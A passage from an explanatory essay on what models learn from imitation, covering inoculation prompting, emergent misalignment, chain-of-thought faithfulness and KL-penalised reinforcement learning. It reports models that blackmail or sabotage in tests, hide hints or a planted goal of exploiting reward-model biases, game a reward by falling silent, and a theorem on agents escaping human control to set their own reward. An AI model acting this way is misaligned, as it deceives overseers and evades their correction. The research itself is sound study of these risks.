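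The explanation doesn't have to be benign. Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the broad misbehaviour that GPT-4.1 otherwise learned from insecure code. This was presumably because the model could attribute the bad code to that instruction, which was later removed.

The content of the instruction matters. One effective version mentioned that the model's code often contained a subtle error. A placebo with very similar wording but no mention of the error had no protective effect. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a small Qwen model that a character named Alice answers in German and one named Bob in Spanish. They then trained it on German answers with the instruction "You are Alice." Afterwards, the model still answered in Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, it answered in German as Bob too, despite the same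 instruction. The instruction therefore protected the model only if it had already learned what to expect of Alice. The effect was weaker in a similar experiment with capital letters.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the method to a surface correlate. They trained Llama 3 8B to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned the ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 2 or less. They then tested it on reviews with the opposite pattern. After ordinary training, the model relied on mentions of ambiance and did badly. Of the training prompts that told the model to rate reviews higher if they mentioned ambiance, the best restored most of the lost accuracy. Prompts that named something else, such as food or shoe size, worked much less well.

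In the same way, a developer training a model on the lender's letters could add the instruction "refuse anyone whose file contains a form". The model could then associate the form's influence with the instruction and learn about debt from the remaining letters. But the developer would already have to know about the form.

Tan and colleagues also offer an explanation that involves no inference about authors. If a model gives a response the probability $p$, the loss on it is $-\log p$. Let $z$ be the score from which the network computes that probability. In the simplest case, with two possible responses, training pushes the score up in proportion to:

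$$-\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = 1 - p$$

If the model assigns insecure code a probability of 1%, training's push toward that code is 0.99. If an instruction raises the probability to 90% before training, the push is 0.10 and the model changes less. On this account, an explanation reduces the change by making the example more probable beforehand.

Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training usually gave more protection when used in training. The correlations were between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they tested. This result fits both accounts, because a prompt that explains the behaviour well also makes it less surprising. Inoculation prompting therefore shows that an explanation can control what a model generalises from the same conduct, but not that the model reasons about who wrote the examples.

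### The wrong reason

A model that infers an author from the text may infer the wrong one, and so attribute to the demonstrator a reason the demonstrator did not have. This differs both from learning the demonstrator's actual reason and from learning a mere correlate of the demonstrator's actions.

Tan and colleagues may have produced an example when they trained GPT-4.1 on short conversations in which the assistant expressed unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos or Soviet-era housing blocks. The answers were harmless, but the model became broadly misaligned. Training on popular tastes had no such effect. The instruction about a malicious, evil assistant reduced the misalignment here as well. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model perceives malign intent in the data. If so, that inference is wrong, since people who enjoy out-of-tune recorder solos are not generally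 malicious.

The insecure code is a less clear case. Security holes usually come from carelessness, but a careless programmer who leaves them in 30% of tasks would have less than a one in 20 billion chance of doing so in twenty consecutive tasks. The assistant in the data does it every time, so sabotage is a reasonable inference. The model's mistake is to generalize from sabotaging code to praising Nazis.

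A wrong reason is harder to detect than a correlate. Suppose the lender refuses people with high debts because they often fail to repay, but the model infers that the lender despises people in debt. Both motives predict the same refusals. When the new regulation puts a form in every file, a model that relies on the form makes bad lending decisions. A model that has learned the wrong motive still refuses the right applicants, so testing its lending decisions would not reveal the mistake. But it can fail at a different task, such as advising someone who has fallen behind on a loan.

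The inferred character may also affect more than how a model talks. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared models fine-tuned to play a character with emergently misaligned ones. Playing a character changed little in what the models internally represented as true, while emergent misalignment changed these representations broadly, including on topics far from the harmful training data.

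### Whether the purpose is only a cue

The teaching purpose prevented broad misbehaviour, but there is evidence that the models did not learn it as a reason for writing insecure code. A person who writes insecure code because a teacher wants examples will write secure code for everyone else. When Tan and colleagues gave held-out coding prompts to models trained on the teaching data, the models wrote insecure code about as often as those trained on the original data.

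Tan and colleagues then added the sentence "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" to the prompts of models trained on the teaching data. The sentence made these models give misaligned answers to unrelated questions in a small fraction of cases, but had no such effect on the original model. If the trained models had learned to act as a helpful assistant who supplies examples to teachers, the sentence should have evoked that assistant instead. Dubiński and colleagues also found significant misalignment in GPT-4.1 after training on the teaching data, provided the test prompts contained cues from it.

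These results support a competing explanation, that the stated purpose is only a textual cue. On this explanation, the model learns to behave badly when the text resembles the training prompts, and it appears harmless on ordinary questions because they don't resemble those prompts. Dubiński and colleagues found that even instructions with the opposite meaning can bring the misalignment back after inoculation. In Tan and colleagues' tests, the instruction "You write secure code" brought it back.

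A model can also learn to tie its behavior to a cue when the training data states no purpose for that behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of ordinary helpful conversations and insecure code, with the code making up 20% of the examples. The model then gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when it was instructed to format its answers as Python strings. Another model was trained on recipes, 20% of which were for poisonous fish dishes. It gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of messages about being bored on a fishing trip and to none about being bored on a road trip.

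The fishing trip shows that the cue need not be a particular phrase, since the training data contained recipes but no trips. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) supports this. A prompt brought back more of the suppressed behaviour when the model's internal activations were closer to those produced by the inoculation prompt, and this similarity predicted the effect better than measures based on the text alone.

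A model can respond to the topic of a sentence but miss the claim made about it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented token to mark text as coming from a "quarantine" environment. Prompts with the token raised misalignment from 0.21 to 0.51 on tasks like those in training, and from 0.17 to 0.37 on others. Prompts about a sandbox or a simulation also raised it, which suggests that the model also responds to related meanings. But negating the inoculation prompt often failed to stop the misbehaviour. The model seems to have responded to the topic of quarantine rather than to the claim that it was in quarantine. The topic is closer to a correlate than to a reason, because how the model should act depends on whether the claim is true.

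An experiment could separate purpose from wording by training copies of one model on the same insecure code, each with a different request. In the first request, a teacher asks for flawed code so that a cybersecurity class can look for the flaws. In the second, a teacher mentions the class but wants a working page where students can upload homework, which gives no reason for the flaws. In the third, an engineer wants flawed code to test a security scanner and mentions no class. If purpose matters, only the copy trained with the homework request should become broadly misaligned. If classroom wording protects the model, only the copy trained with the scanner request should.

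In the second half of the experiment, the copies would receive requests with nearly the same wording but new purposes, only some of which call for flawed code. A copy that had learned the reason would write flawed code only where the flaws would help the person asking. The tests so far suggest that models trained on the teaching data would fail this part.

Two studies have built parts of such an experiment. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) wrote messages from people who wanted either sympathy for a difficulty or help with it, and matched the wording so closely that a classifier that only counted words scored 0.57, close to guessing. Classifiers using the models' activations scored between 0.71 and 0.86. The models therefore represented a purpose that nobody had stated, but it had only a weak effect on whether they offered solutions. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) attaches negated and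 unrelated instructions to clean training examples. The model sees good behaviour alongside wording that would otherwise set off the bad behaviour, which pushes it to take the negation into account. According to the paper's full title, this method narrows the triggers for the bad behaviour.

### Explanations that are not in the prompt

The problem of cues largely disappears if the model never receives the explanation as input. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* used this design in 2023. Its agents learned by imitating an expert in a simple world of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. In the training data, the rewarded object was the odd one out in all three features, so the expert's choices didn't show which feature mattered. Each agent also had to predict written explanations that named one of the three. When the tests put the odd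 colour, the odd shape and the odd texture on different objects, agents tended to choose the object that was odd in the feature their explanations had named.

This is the clearest case in which the same conduct with different reasons led to different behaviour. The agents produced the explanations as output during training, so no phrase in the input could have triggered their choices in the tests. But the same training could easily teach a wrong reason, because the expert's choices fitted all three explanations equally well and the agents followed whichever one they had learned to predict. If the expert had chosen by colour, agents trained to predict an explanation that named shape would probably have chosen by shape just as consistently.

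Other agents learned a lot without explanations. In one task, five variables influenced each other in a pattern that changed every time. An expert set each variable in turn, watched what happened, and then chose the setting that would raise a target variable most. The fourth variable never influenced the fifth in the training data. When it did in the tests, the agents discovered this by experiment and came close to the best possible score. Their behavior matched the expert's strategy better than it matched simple rules, such as repeating whatever had given the highest value.

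The difference probably arose because the agents could see this expert's reasons. The expert's final choice depended on the results of the experiments, which the agents also saw, and it changed whenever those results changed. Demonstrations alone can therefore pass on a reason if the data contain the facts it depends on and those facts vary. The case of the rewarded object was different because its three odd features always occurred together.

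Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, ran a similar test on language models with up to 110 billion parameters. The model acts as a dispatcher who assigns ships to trade routes. They first trained it on invented documents, some describing dispatchers who follow a charter of rules and others describing dispatchers who maximise profit. All the versions then learned from 8,192 assignments in which the charter and profit favoured the same choice, and were tested on cases where the two conflicted. In a further version, they replaced 164 of the assignments (2%) with ones that went against the motive in the documents.

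| Motive in the documents | Assignments in training | Test choices that fit the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | All fit both motives | 90% |
| Charter | 2% favour profit | 13% |
| Profit | All fit both motives | 92% |
| Profit | 2% favour the charter | 46% |

The documents determined how the model generalised when the conduct fit more than one motive, even though the prompt did not repeat them. Baines and colleagues treat the effect of the 2% as a sign that the method is brittle. They are right from a developer's point of view, because real training data contain mistakes, and a few of them could undo the intended motive.

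For an imitator, the change is more reasonable than it looks. The dispatcher had to choose between the motives in only 164 assignments, and made the same choice every time. The other 8,028 assignments are no evidence either way. Someone who had read that a colleague always follows the charter, and then saw the colleague break it in all 164 of those cases, should stop believing the description. By that standard, the models trained on profit documents changed too little.

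The effect of describing a reason also carried over only partly to new cases. The charter had seven clauses, two of which never came up in the assignments. With the documents, the largest model followed those two 53% of the time, up from 19%, and a 27-billion-parameter model followed them 37% of the time, up from 26%. Both models followed the other five clauses almost perfectly, and a model that had adopted the charter as its reason would have followed these two about as well.

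### Explained decisions and bare examples

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic compared the two kinds of training on Claude Sonnet 4. When a test gave the model a goal and an unethical way to reach it, the model chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime in 22% of runs on average. They first trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant declined to misbehave, which lowered the rate only to 15%.

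They then generated new responses to similar scenarios with an added instruction to think about ethics, which they removed before training. They again kept only responses in which the assistant declined. These responses discussed the assistant's values more often, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%. Examples with better reasoning thus removed about 86% of the misbehaviour, compared with about a third for bare examples of the right decision. The results were similar when they limited every data set to 8,000 examples.

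Reasons also carried over from one kind of situation to another. In another data set, the assistant advised users facing ethical dilemmas, so it never had to resist temptation itself. Training on about 3 million tokens of this data worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of the scenarios with good reasoning, and lowered the rate to about 1%. In the last step of making the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the principles Anthropic had written for it. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

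The comparison does not isolate the effect of the reasons, because Kutasov and colleagues generated new responses, and the better ones may also have been more careful or more varied. A stricter test would keep the decision word for word and add either a reason or an equally polished passage about something else. The model also writes out its considerations before it acts, so it may have learned to write ethical passages and then act consistently with them.

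*RoboTalk* (2026) compares models fine-tuned with and without written rationales for the demonstrated commands. The task, coordinating several robots, has no ethical content.

| Model | Trained on rationales | Success on training tasks | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 82% | 45% |
| Standard | Yes | 83% | 58% |
| Reasoning | No | 72% | 50% |
| Reasoning | Yes | 80% | 71% |

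For the standard model, the rationales made almost no difference on the training tasks but a 13-point difference on new ones. One would expect this if the demonstrations alone were consistent with more than one reason. More demonstrations of the same tasks kept improving success on those tasks, but not reliably on new ones.

Models that learn to predict people's choices show a similar gap. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) studied reward models, which judge which of two answers a person would prefer. When trained only on people's choices, the models agreed with those choices more often, but their reasons shifted from specific evidence, such as the location of an error, to generic remarks and comments on style. Adding people's reasons to the training raised their agreement with those reasons by 12.13% on data like the training data, but by only 1.4% on a different kind. The models had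 learned people's reasons for familiar comparisons much better than they had learned how to find such reasons in new ones.

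## Whether the reasons a model gives are the ones it acts on

Training on people's explanations can teach a model why people act as they do only if the explanations are true. When people are wrong about their own reasons, the training data pairs their decisions with false explanations. A model that learned to explain itself just as people do would repeat such mistakes. It could also give explanations that are true of people but not of the model.

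### Reasons that did not cause the choice

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) collected the best-known evidence that people misreport their reasons in good faith. In what looked like a consumer survey, 52 passers-by were asked which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice. When the interviewers asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

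In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word-association task. Memorising "ocean-moon", for example, made them more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Eight such cues raised the share of target answers from 10% to 20% on average. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never gave one as a reason for their answers. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. Some of them were presumably right, since about half of those who gave a target answer would have given it without the cue. When asked directly, about a third said the pairs had probably had an effect. But for some target words, far more students reported an effect than the cue could have influenced, and for others nobody reported one.

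Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by judging which causes would be plausible, using theories about behaviour they already held, rather than by observing the actual causes. The best support for this comes from a study in which 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, where a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. This made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact, and those who had not read it predicted almost the same effect.

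Human writing is full of theories about why people do things, so a language model can learn to give a plausible explanation for a choice without any information about what caused it.

People sometimes report their reasons accurately. Nisbett and Wilson expect this when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. They admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't show how often people make such mistakes in everyday life. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argued that Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research was selective, and that participants may have been responding to cues about what the experimenters expected.

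*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics confuse a decision process with its causes. A shopper may be right that she chose a pair of stockings because it seemed the best. In Davidson's terms, she wanted good stockings and believed that these were the best, and their position explains only why she believed it. This defends part of her explanation, but not any claim that the pair had a finer knit. It also doesn't help an imitator much, because position is what predicts the next shopper's choice.

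That defence works less well against an experiment by Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% by any measure, including an interview afterwards. They noticed swaps no more often when the two faces looked very different.

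Independent raters found the explanations of swapped choices as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real ones. Some participants cited features that only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman, and these can't have caused the choice. Other explanations clearly came from the original decision, as when someone gave a smile as the reason while holding a picture of a solemn face. Many were too general to assign to either face.

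The experiment shows that people can give a false reason as sincerely and specifically as a true one. Someone who has only the written explanation often couldn't tell which it was, and neither could a model that learns from it. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary explanations are false, because these participants were explaining choices they hadn't made. Johansson and colleagues call the view that made-up reasons are the norm a "radical reading" of their results.

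### What a perfect imitator would write

Suppose the stocking interviews became training data, with each record listing the four pairs from left to right, followed by the shopper's choice and explanation. A model would have to use position to predict the choice, and what shoppers find plausible to predict the explanation. The model with the lowest loss would therefore favour the right-most pair and then praise the fabric. It would have learned both what influenced the shoppers and what they mistakenly believed had influenced them. A model that wrote "I chose this pair because it was on the right" would describe its own choice more accurately but imitate the shoppers less well.

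A false explanation is therefore no evidence that a model has failed to learn the causes of human decisions, nor is a human-sounding one evidence that it has learned them. A model that always chose the second pair from the left could learn to praise the fabric in the same words people use.

### How a model adds

In the stocking example, the explanation is false of the people who gave it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an explanation that is true of people but false of the model. Researchers traced the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other worked out that its last digit was 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the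 tens.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by simulating people's written explanations, but had to learn to add "in its head" without such guidance. Most people who wrote about carrying the 1 used that method themselves, whereas the model learned to describe it while adding in a different way.

Anthropic cautions that its technique captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. The example is also limited because the model answered in one word and explained its answer afterwards, as the shoppers did. If it had written out the digits first, it might actually have carried the 1. Many current models are trained to write out their reasoning before answering, called chain-of-thought reasoning, and researchers have tested whether this text reflects what determines the answer.

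### Admitting a hint

The usual test is to insert a hint into a question and check whether the model's answer changes. If it does, the hint influenced the answer, and researchers can check whether the written reasoning acknowledges that influence. A model can answer the same question with and without the hint, whereas Nisbett and Wilson had to compare groups of people, because someone who has already answered a question can't answer it again as if for the first time.

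According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority figure or a pattern in the positions of the correct options. These features influenced the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their written reasoning.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the test to models trained to reason at length. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omission. When a model was trained with reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, it acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

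Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, whose parameters are publicly available, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints included an answer suggested by the user, a visual pattern and metadata. They changed the model's answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those with a hint. Among these runs, the share in which the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this share better than model size did.

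These rates are higher than those Chen and colleagues found, but they depend heavily on what counts as an admission. Young classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For answers suggested by the user, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the reported rate of 53.9% for those hints is especially uncertain. The study also doesn't cover the leading closed models of 2026.

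The improvement over older models is probably real, though. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason mentioned cues that influenced their answers significantly more often than other models, even after correcting for false positives. It hypothesizes that rewarding answers by fixed rules encourages honest reasoning.

How often a model appears to disclose its reasons also depends on which part of its output researchers read. Many models write private reasoning, known as thinking tokens, before the answer that the user sees. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the thinking mentioned the hint but the visible answer did not. Both mentioned it in 32.4% of cases and neither did in 11.8%. Only the answer mentioned it in 0.5%, compared with the 4% one would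 expect if mentions in the thinking and in the answer were unrelated.

Young interprets a similar gap to mean that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in the answer. That goes beyond the evidence, because these figures come from keyword searches. A model can mention a hint, write that it will ignore it, and still be swayed by it. Visible answers also leave out most of the thinking, so researchers would need to know whether the answers omit hints more often than other considerations.

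By Nisbett and Wilson's account, a person should be able to report that a hint in the prompt influenced their answer, because the hint is noticeable and a plausible cause. But people often don't write down that they took an answer from someone else, and worked solutions in textbooks derive their answers from the subject matter. A model that imitates such writing would produce a derivation whether or not the derivation led it to the answer. The hint tests can't show that this is why the models don't mention hints, since all the models tested also had training beyond imitation.

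### When the written reasoning does the work

A defender of written reasoning can reply that a written reason becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next word. The reason can then determine what the model writes next, even if the model first learned to write it by imitation. Suppose the model that imitates the lender has to assess the applicant's debts in writing before it decides. If its decision depends on that assessment, the model is acting on debt as a reason as well as stating it.

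Researchers can test this by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes too. Lanham and colleagues did so in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes, and Young reports that the effect on the answer varied considerably between tasks. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, tested the instructions as well. Let $Z$ be the instructions, $X$ the written reasoning and $Y$ the answer, scored as right or wrong. The effect of the reasoning is the change in average accuracy when someone sets it from outside and keeps the instructions fixed:

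$$E(Y \mid Z, do(X)) - E(Y \mid Z)$$

Bao and colleagues then did the reverse, changing the instructions while keeping the reasoning fixed. If the model acts on its stated reasoning, changing that reasoning should change the answer, and a misleading remark in the instructions should not affect the answer once the reasoning is in place. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-3.5, now an old model, on three kinds of mathematical problem.

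| Change made by the researchers | Addition | Word problems | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 74% | 45% |
| Correct reasoning substituted | 77% | 100% | 64% |
| Random errors put into the reasoning | 76% | 2% | 0% |
| Wrong answer suggested in the instructions | 23% | 75% | 41% |

On the word problems, the answer depended on the reasoning and not on the suggestion. On addition, the model ignored the written steps, even when they were correct, and followed the suggestion. This fits what Anthropic later found inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, which could add without carrying out the steps it described. On multiplication, both mattered. Errors in the reasoning made the answers wrong, and a wrong suggestion reduced accuracy from 64% to 49% even when the reasoning was correct.

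The result for word problems is the best evidence here that a written reason can affect the model's answer. It may overstate how much the individual steps matter, because the reasoning for a word problem usually ends with the answer, and the model may simply have copied it. Across four models and six tasks, only four of the 24 combinations showed this pattern, in which only the reasoning affected the answer directly. In ten, both the reasoning and the instructions did. In five, only the instructions did, and in the other five neither had a clear effect.

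Bao and colleagues also found that adding two worked examples to GPT-3.5's prompt raised the average effect of its reasoning on its answer from 0.208 to 0.251. In versions of Mistral-7B, the effect fell from 0.204 after pretraining to 0.179 after fine-tuning on instructions, and to 0.138 after training on human preferences. The pretrained version, which is the closest to a pure imitator, thus relied most on its written reasoning, though this result comes from one small model.

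The test doesn't show why a model wrote a particular step, as another of Anthropic's examples illustrates. A user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, which it couldn't compute itself, and said that he had worked it out and got 4. The model worked backwards from the 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it. If someone changed the 0.8 to 0.6, the model would presumably answer 3, so the test would show that the written step influences the answer, but not that the model wrote 0.8 only because of the user's suggestion.

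Bao and colleagues' test would miss this influence, because they kept the reasoning fixed when they added a suggestion. A hint test can detect it, because the model writes its reasoning after reading the hint. The lender's imitator could have the same problem. If a form in the file leads the model to write that the debts are too high, the decision follows the assessment but still depends on the form. To find out, someone would have to add a form to the file of an applicant with low debts and let the model write a new assessment.

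For some tasks, developers can guarantee that the answer comes from the written reasoning. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which the model translates a question into a program, and running the program produces the answer. This works only for questions that can be put into code, and it doesn't guarantee that the model wrote the program for the right reasons.

### Using explanations as evidence

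An explanation is most useful for suggesting what to test. If a model writes that it refused an applicant because of her debts, researchers can lower the debts and change nothing else in the file, then restore the debts and remove a form from the file. If the decision changes with the debts but not with the form, the explanation was right about that case. The evidence for this comes from the tests, which would have shown that the decision depended on the debts even if the model had given no explanation.

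A model's explanation counts as evidence in its own right only if it depends on what is happening inside the model and not just on what people usually write. Researchers could test this by changing a model's internal state while keeping the text the same, then checking whether its explanation changes to match. IBM's *When AI models begin to notice their own thoughts* reports that Anthropic's most advanced models detected such changes in rare cases. Detecting a change is also easier than identifying which of several considerations led to a decision.

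Internal evidence can also contradict what a model writes about itself. Anthropic describes an experiment in which researchers trained a version of Claude with the hidden goal of exploiting the biases of the models that score its answers. It tended not to reveal this goal when asked, but the researchers found internal features that represented those biases.

A model's explanations are least reliable when its actions don't reveal its motive, which is also when they would be most valuable. A model imitating Davidson's poisoner might write that it acted to spare Charles pain, because poisoners with either motive tend to write that, and its actions might not show whether this was true.

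## Whether the safety argument covers models trained beyond imitation

If training ensured that a model did only what people do, nobody would need the model's own account of its motives. The argument that imitation is safe depends on such training, and Cohen and Hutter make it only for systems trained solely to imitate humans. The leading AI companies also train their models by reinforcement learning after pretraining, so those models are no longer pure imitators.

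### What changes after pretraining

Suppose a pretrained model has one chance in a thousand of solving a programming task with a trick that no programmer has ever used. More pretraining on human code would lower that chance, because the trick never appears there. If the trick passes the tests, reinforcement learning raises the chance, because the reward depends only on the score. The safety argument needs training to push the model toward being indistinguishable from people, and this reinforcement learning doesn't.

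Models trained this way can also outdo the people they learned from, at least in some respects. The *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes a break-in by OpenAI's own agents, models that use tools to work through a task by themselves. The agents found previously unknown security holes, and OpenAI warns that such attacks no longer depend on how much individual human attackers can keep track of and coordinate.

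Some training on a model's own attempts is hard to avoid, since it can correct an imitator's self-delusion, as it largely did for the padlock model. But those attempts are not human behaviour, so the more a model learns from their results, the weaker the claim that it does only what a person would do.

How much weaker the safety argument becomes depends on what the training changes. The padlock model mainly learned to predict its own failures, whereas retraining on winning card games changed how the model played. Ortega and colleagues' alternative, in which an expert corrects the model's attempts, would still train the model to imitate a human. Reinforcement learning on difficult tasks is closer to the card-game retraining.

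### The penalty for straying

Developers have a compromise, which is to reward the model for good results but penalise it for moving away from the imitator it started as. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \beta) = \sum_{a} \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\beta$ is the imitator, and $a$ ranges over everything they might write. If the imitator would write something one time in 22,000 and the model in training always writes it, the distance is about 10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the imitator would never write it, the distance is infinite. Cohen and colleagues sum up the principle as "Don't do anything I wouldn't do", and wrote in 2024 that all the most advanced language models were trained with such a penalty.

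The objection is that the penalty measures distance from the imitator, not from the person. Suppose a person would never send a certain email, but the imitator is uncertain and assigns a 1% chance to sending it. It is still a good imitator, since the person's distance from it is only 0.01 nats. A trained model that also sends the email 1% of the time matches the imitator exactly, so it incurs no penalty, even though its distance from the person is infinite.

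A careful imitator has to be unsure in this way when it meets something new. Cohen and colleagues prove a theorem about an ideal imitator that considers every computer program as a possible explanation of its data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Once any event happens that is new in the imitator's history, some policy can collect almost the highest possible reward while staying close to the imitator for the rest of its existence. The policy's total distance from the imitator is at most an amount proportional to the length of a program that detects the event, specifies the reward, and searches for a plan to get it, plus the length of one number that the search needs.

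The proof pairs each explanation of the human data with a twin that predicts the same behaviour until the new event and reward-seeking behaviour afterwards. Since the two make the same predictions about everything in the data, no amount of data can change their relative weights. If the twin is 1,000 bits longer, the ideal imitator still gives it a weight of at least $2^{-1000}$, so a trained model can behave as the twin predicts for a total penalty of at most 693 nats. Over a million tokens, that averages at most about 0.0007 nats per token.

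This is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's view that pure imitators are safe. An imitator that only samples from its predictions would almost never act on an explanation with a share of $2^{-1000}$. Reinforcement learning, however, searches for whatever earns reward, and it can make the twin's behaviour certain if the penalty is small enough. The theorem is a warning about safety if we also assume that near-maximal reward is bad for people. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that can permanently keep its reward near the maximum only by escaping human control and setting the reward itself.

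More data would help very little. Some simple events would no longer be new, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous data sets. However, their imitator is an ideal that nobody can run. A neural network trained on the same data might give the twins no weight, or far more weight than the ideal imitator would.

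### The silent teacher

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues had the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model with no further training, play a student. A second model, which started from Mixtral's predictions, played a teacher and was trained with reinforcement learning. After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. The researchers limited the teacher's total distance from Mixtral to 10 nats per conversation in some runs and 20 in others.

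With an allowance of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then gave empty replies, which the classifier scored at a neutral 0.5. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens, so shorter turns meant more rewards, and the teacher even switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. It used much of its allowance in the first few turns. Once a transcript contains several silences, Mixtral itself predicts more of them, so staying silent uses almost none of the allowance. With 10 nats, the teacher managed to stay silent only part of the time.

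In paired comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 rated the trained teacher above plain Mixtral 15.3% of the time with an allowance of 10 nats and 11.3% with 20. Lengthening the conversations without raising the total allowance did not weaken the effect. Empty replies stayed about as frequent with 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total distance, because a low average per token can hide one early switch to inhuman behaviour.

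Cohen and colleagues also argue that the teacher had moved further from people than from Mixtral. A divergence of 10 nats is enough to turn a one-in-22,000 behaviour into a certainty, and they doubt that one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. This is a guess, since nobody counted. Web text contains plenty of broken transcripts, so Mixtral may have learned some of this silence from its data. The experiment also had no unprecedented event, and they acknowledge that silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. The experiment therefore supports the claim that reinforcement can amplify simple behaviours that are unlikely in an imitator, but it does not test the rest of the theorem.

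Cohen and colleagues propose measuring a trained model's distance from the imitator that asks for help, a principle they call "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Under the design's assumptions, this imitator never makes an action more probable than the human demonstrator would. A trained model is therefore at least as far from the imitator as from the demonstrator, so limiting its distance from the imitator also limits its distance from the demonstrator. In the email example, the imitator would give the email zero probability, so a trained model that ever sent it would exceed any limit. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and such a model would sometimes have to stop and ask for help and might never become as capable as an unrestricted one.

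### A character that survives training

A model might also stay close to people without a penalty if later training only reshapes a human-like character from pretraining. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) defend such a view in *The Persona Selection Model*, published on Anthropic's research blog. On their account, a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems from stories. Later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. Each training example makes the Assistant more like a character who would give the response in that example.

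On this view, the argument from hidden states extends to later training, which would change how much weight each possible character gets, as a prompt does, but leave the set of characters largely unchanged. The view explains why training a model on insecure code can make it misbehave broadly, and why this doesn't happen when the prompts in the training data ask for insecure code, though the rival explanations of those results apply here too.

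Marks and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, without any examples of it doing so. The model wrote in German when told to answer as Pangolin. They also cite researchers who found internal features that respond to sycophancy or secrecy in human writing and produce the same trait in the Assistant when artificially activated. The Assistant evidently uses some of what the model learned about people.

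The way a model talks about itself is weaker evidence. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Marks and colleagues attribute this to the model simulating the Assistant as a human. But nearly everyone who writes about the evolution of appetite uses these phrases, so a model that had learned only the phrases would also use them.

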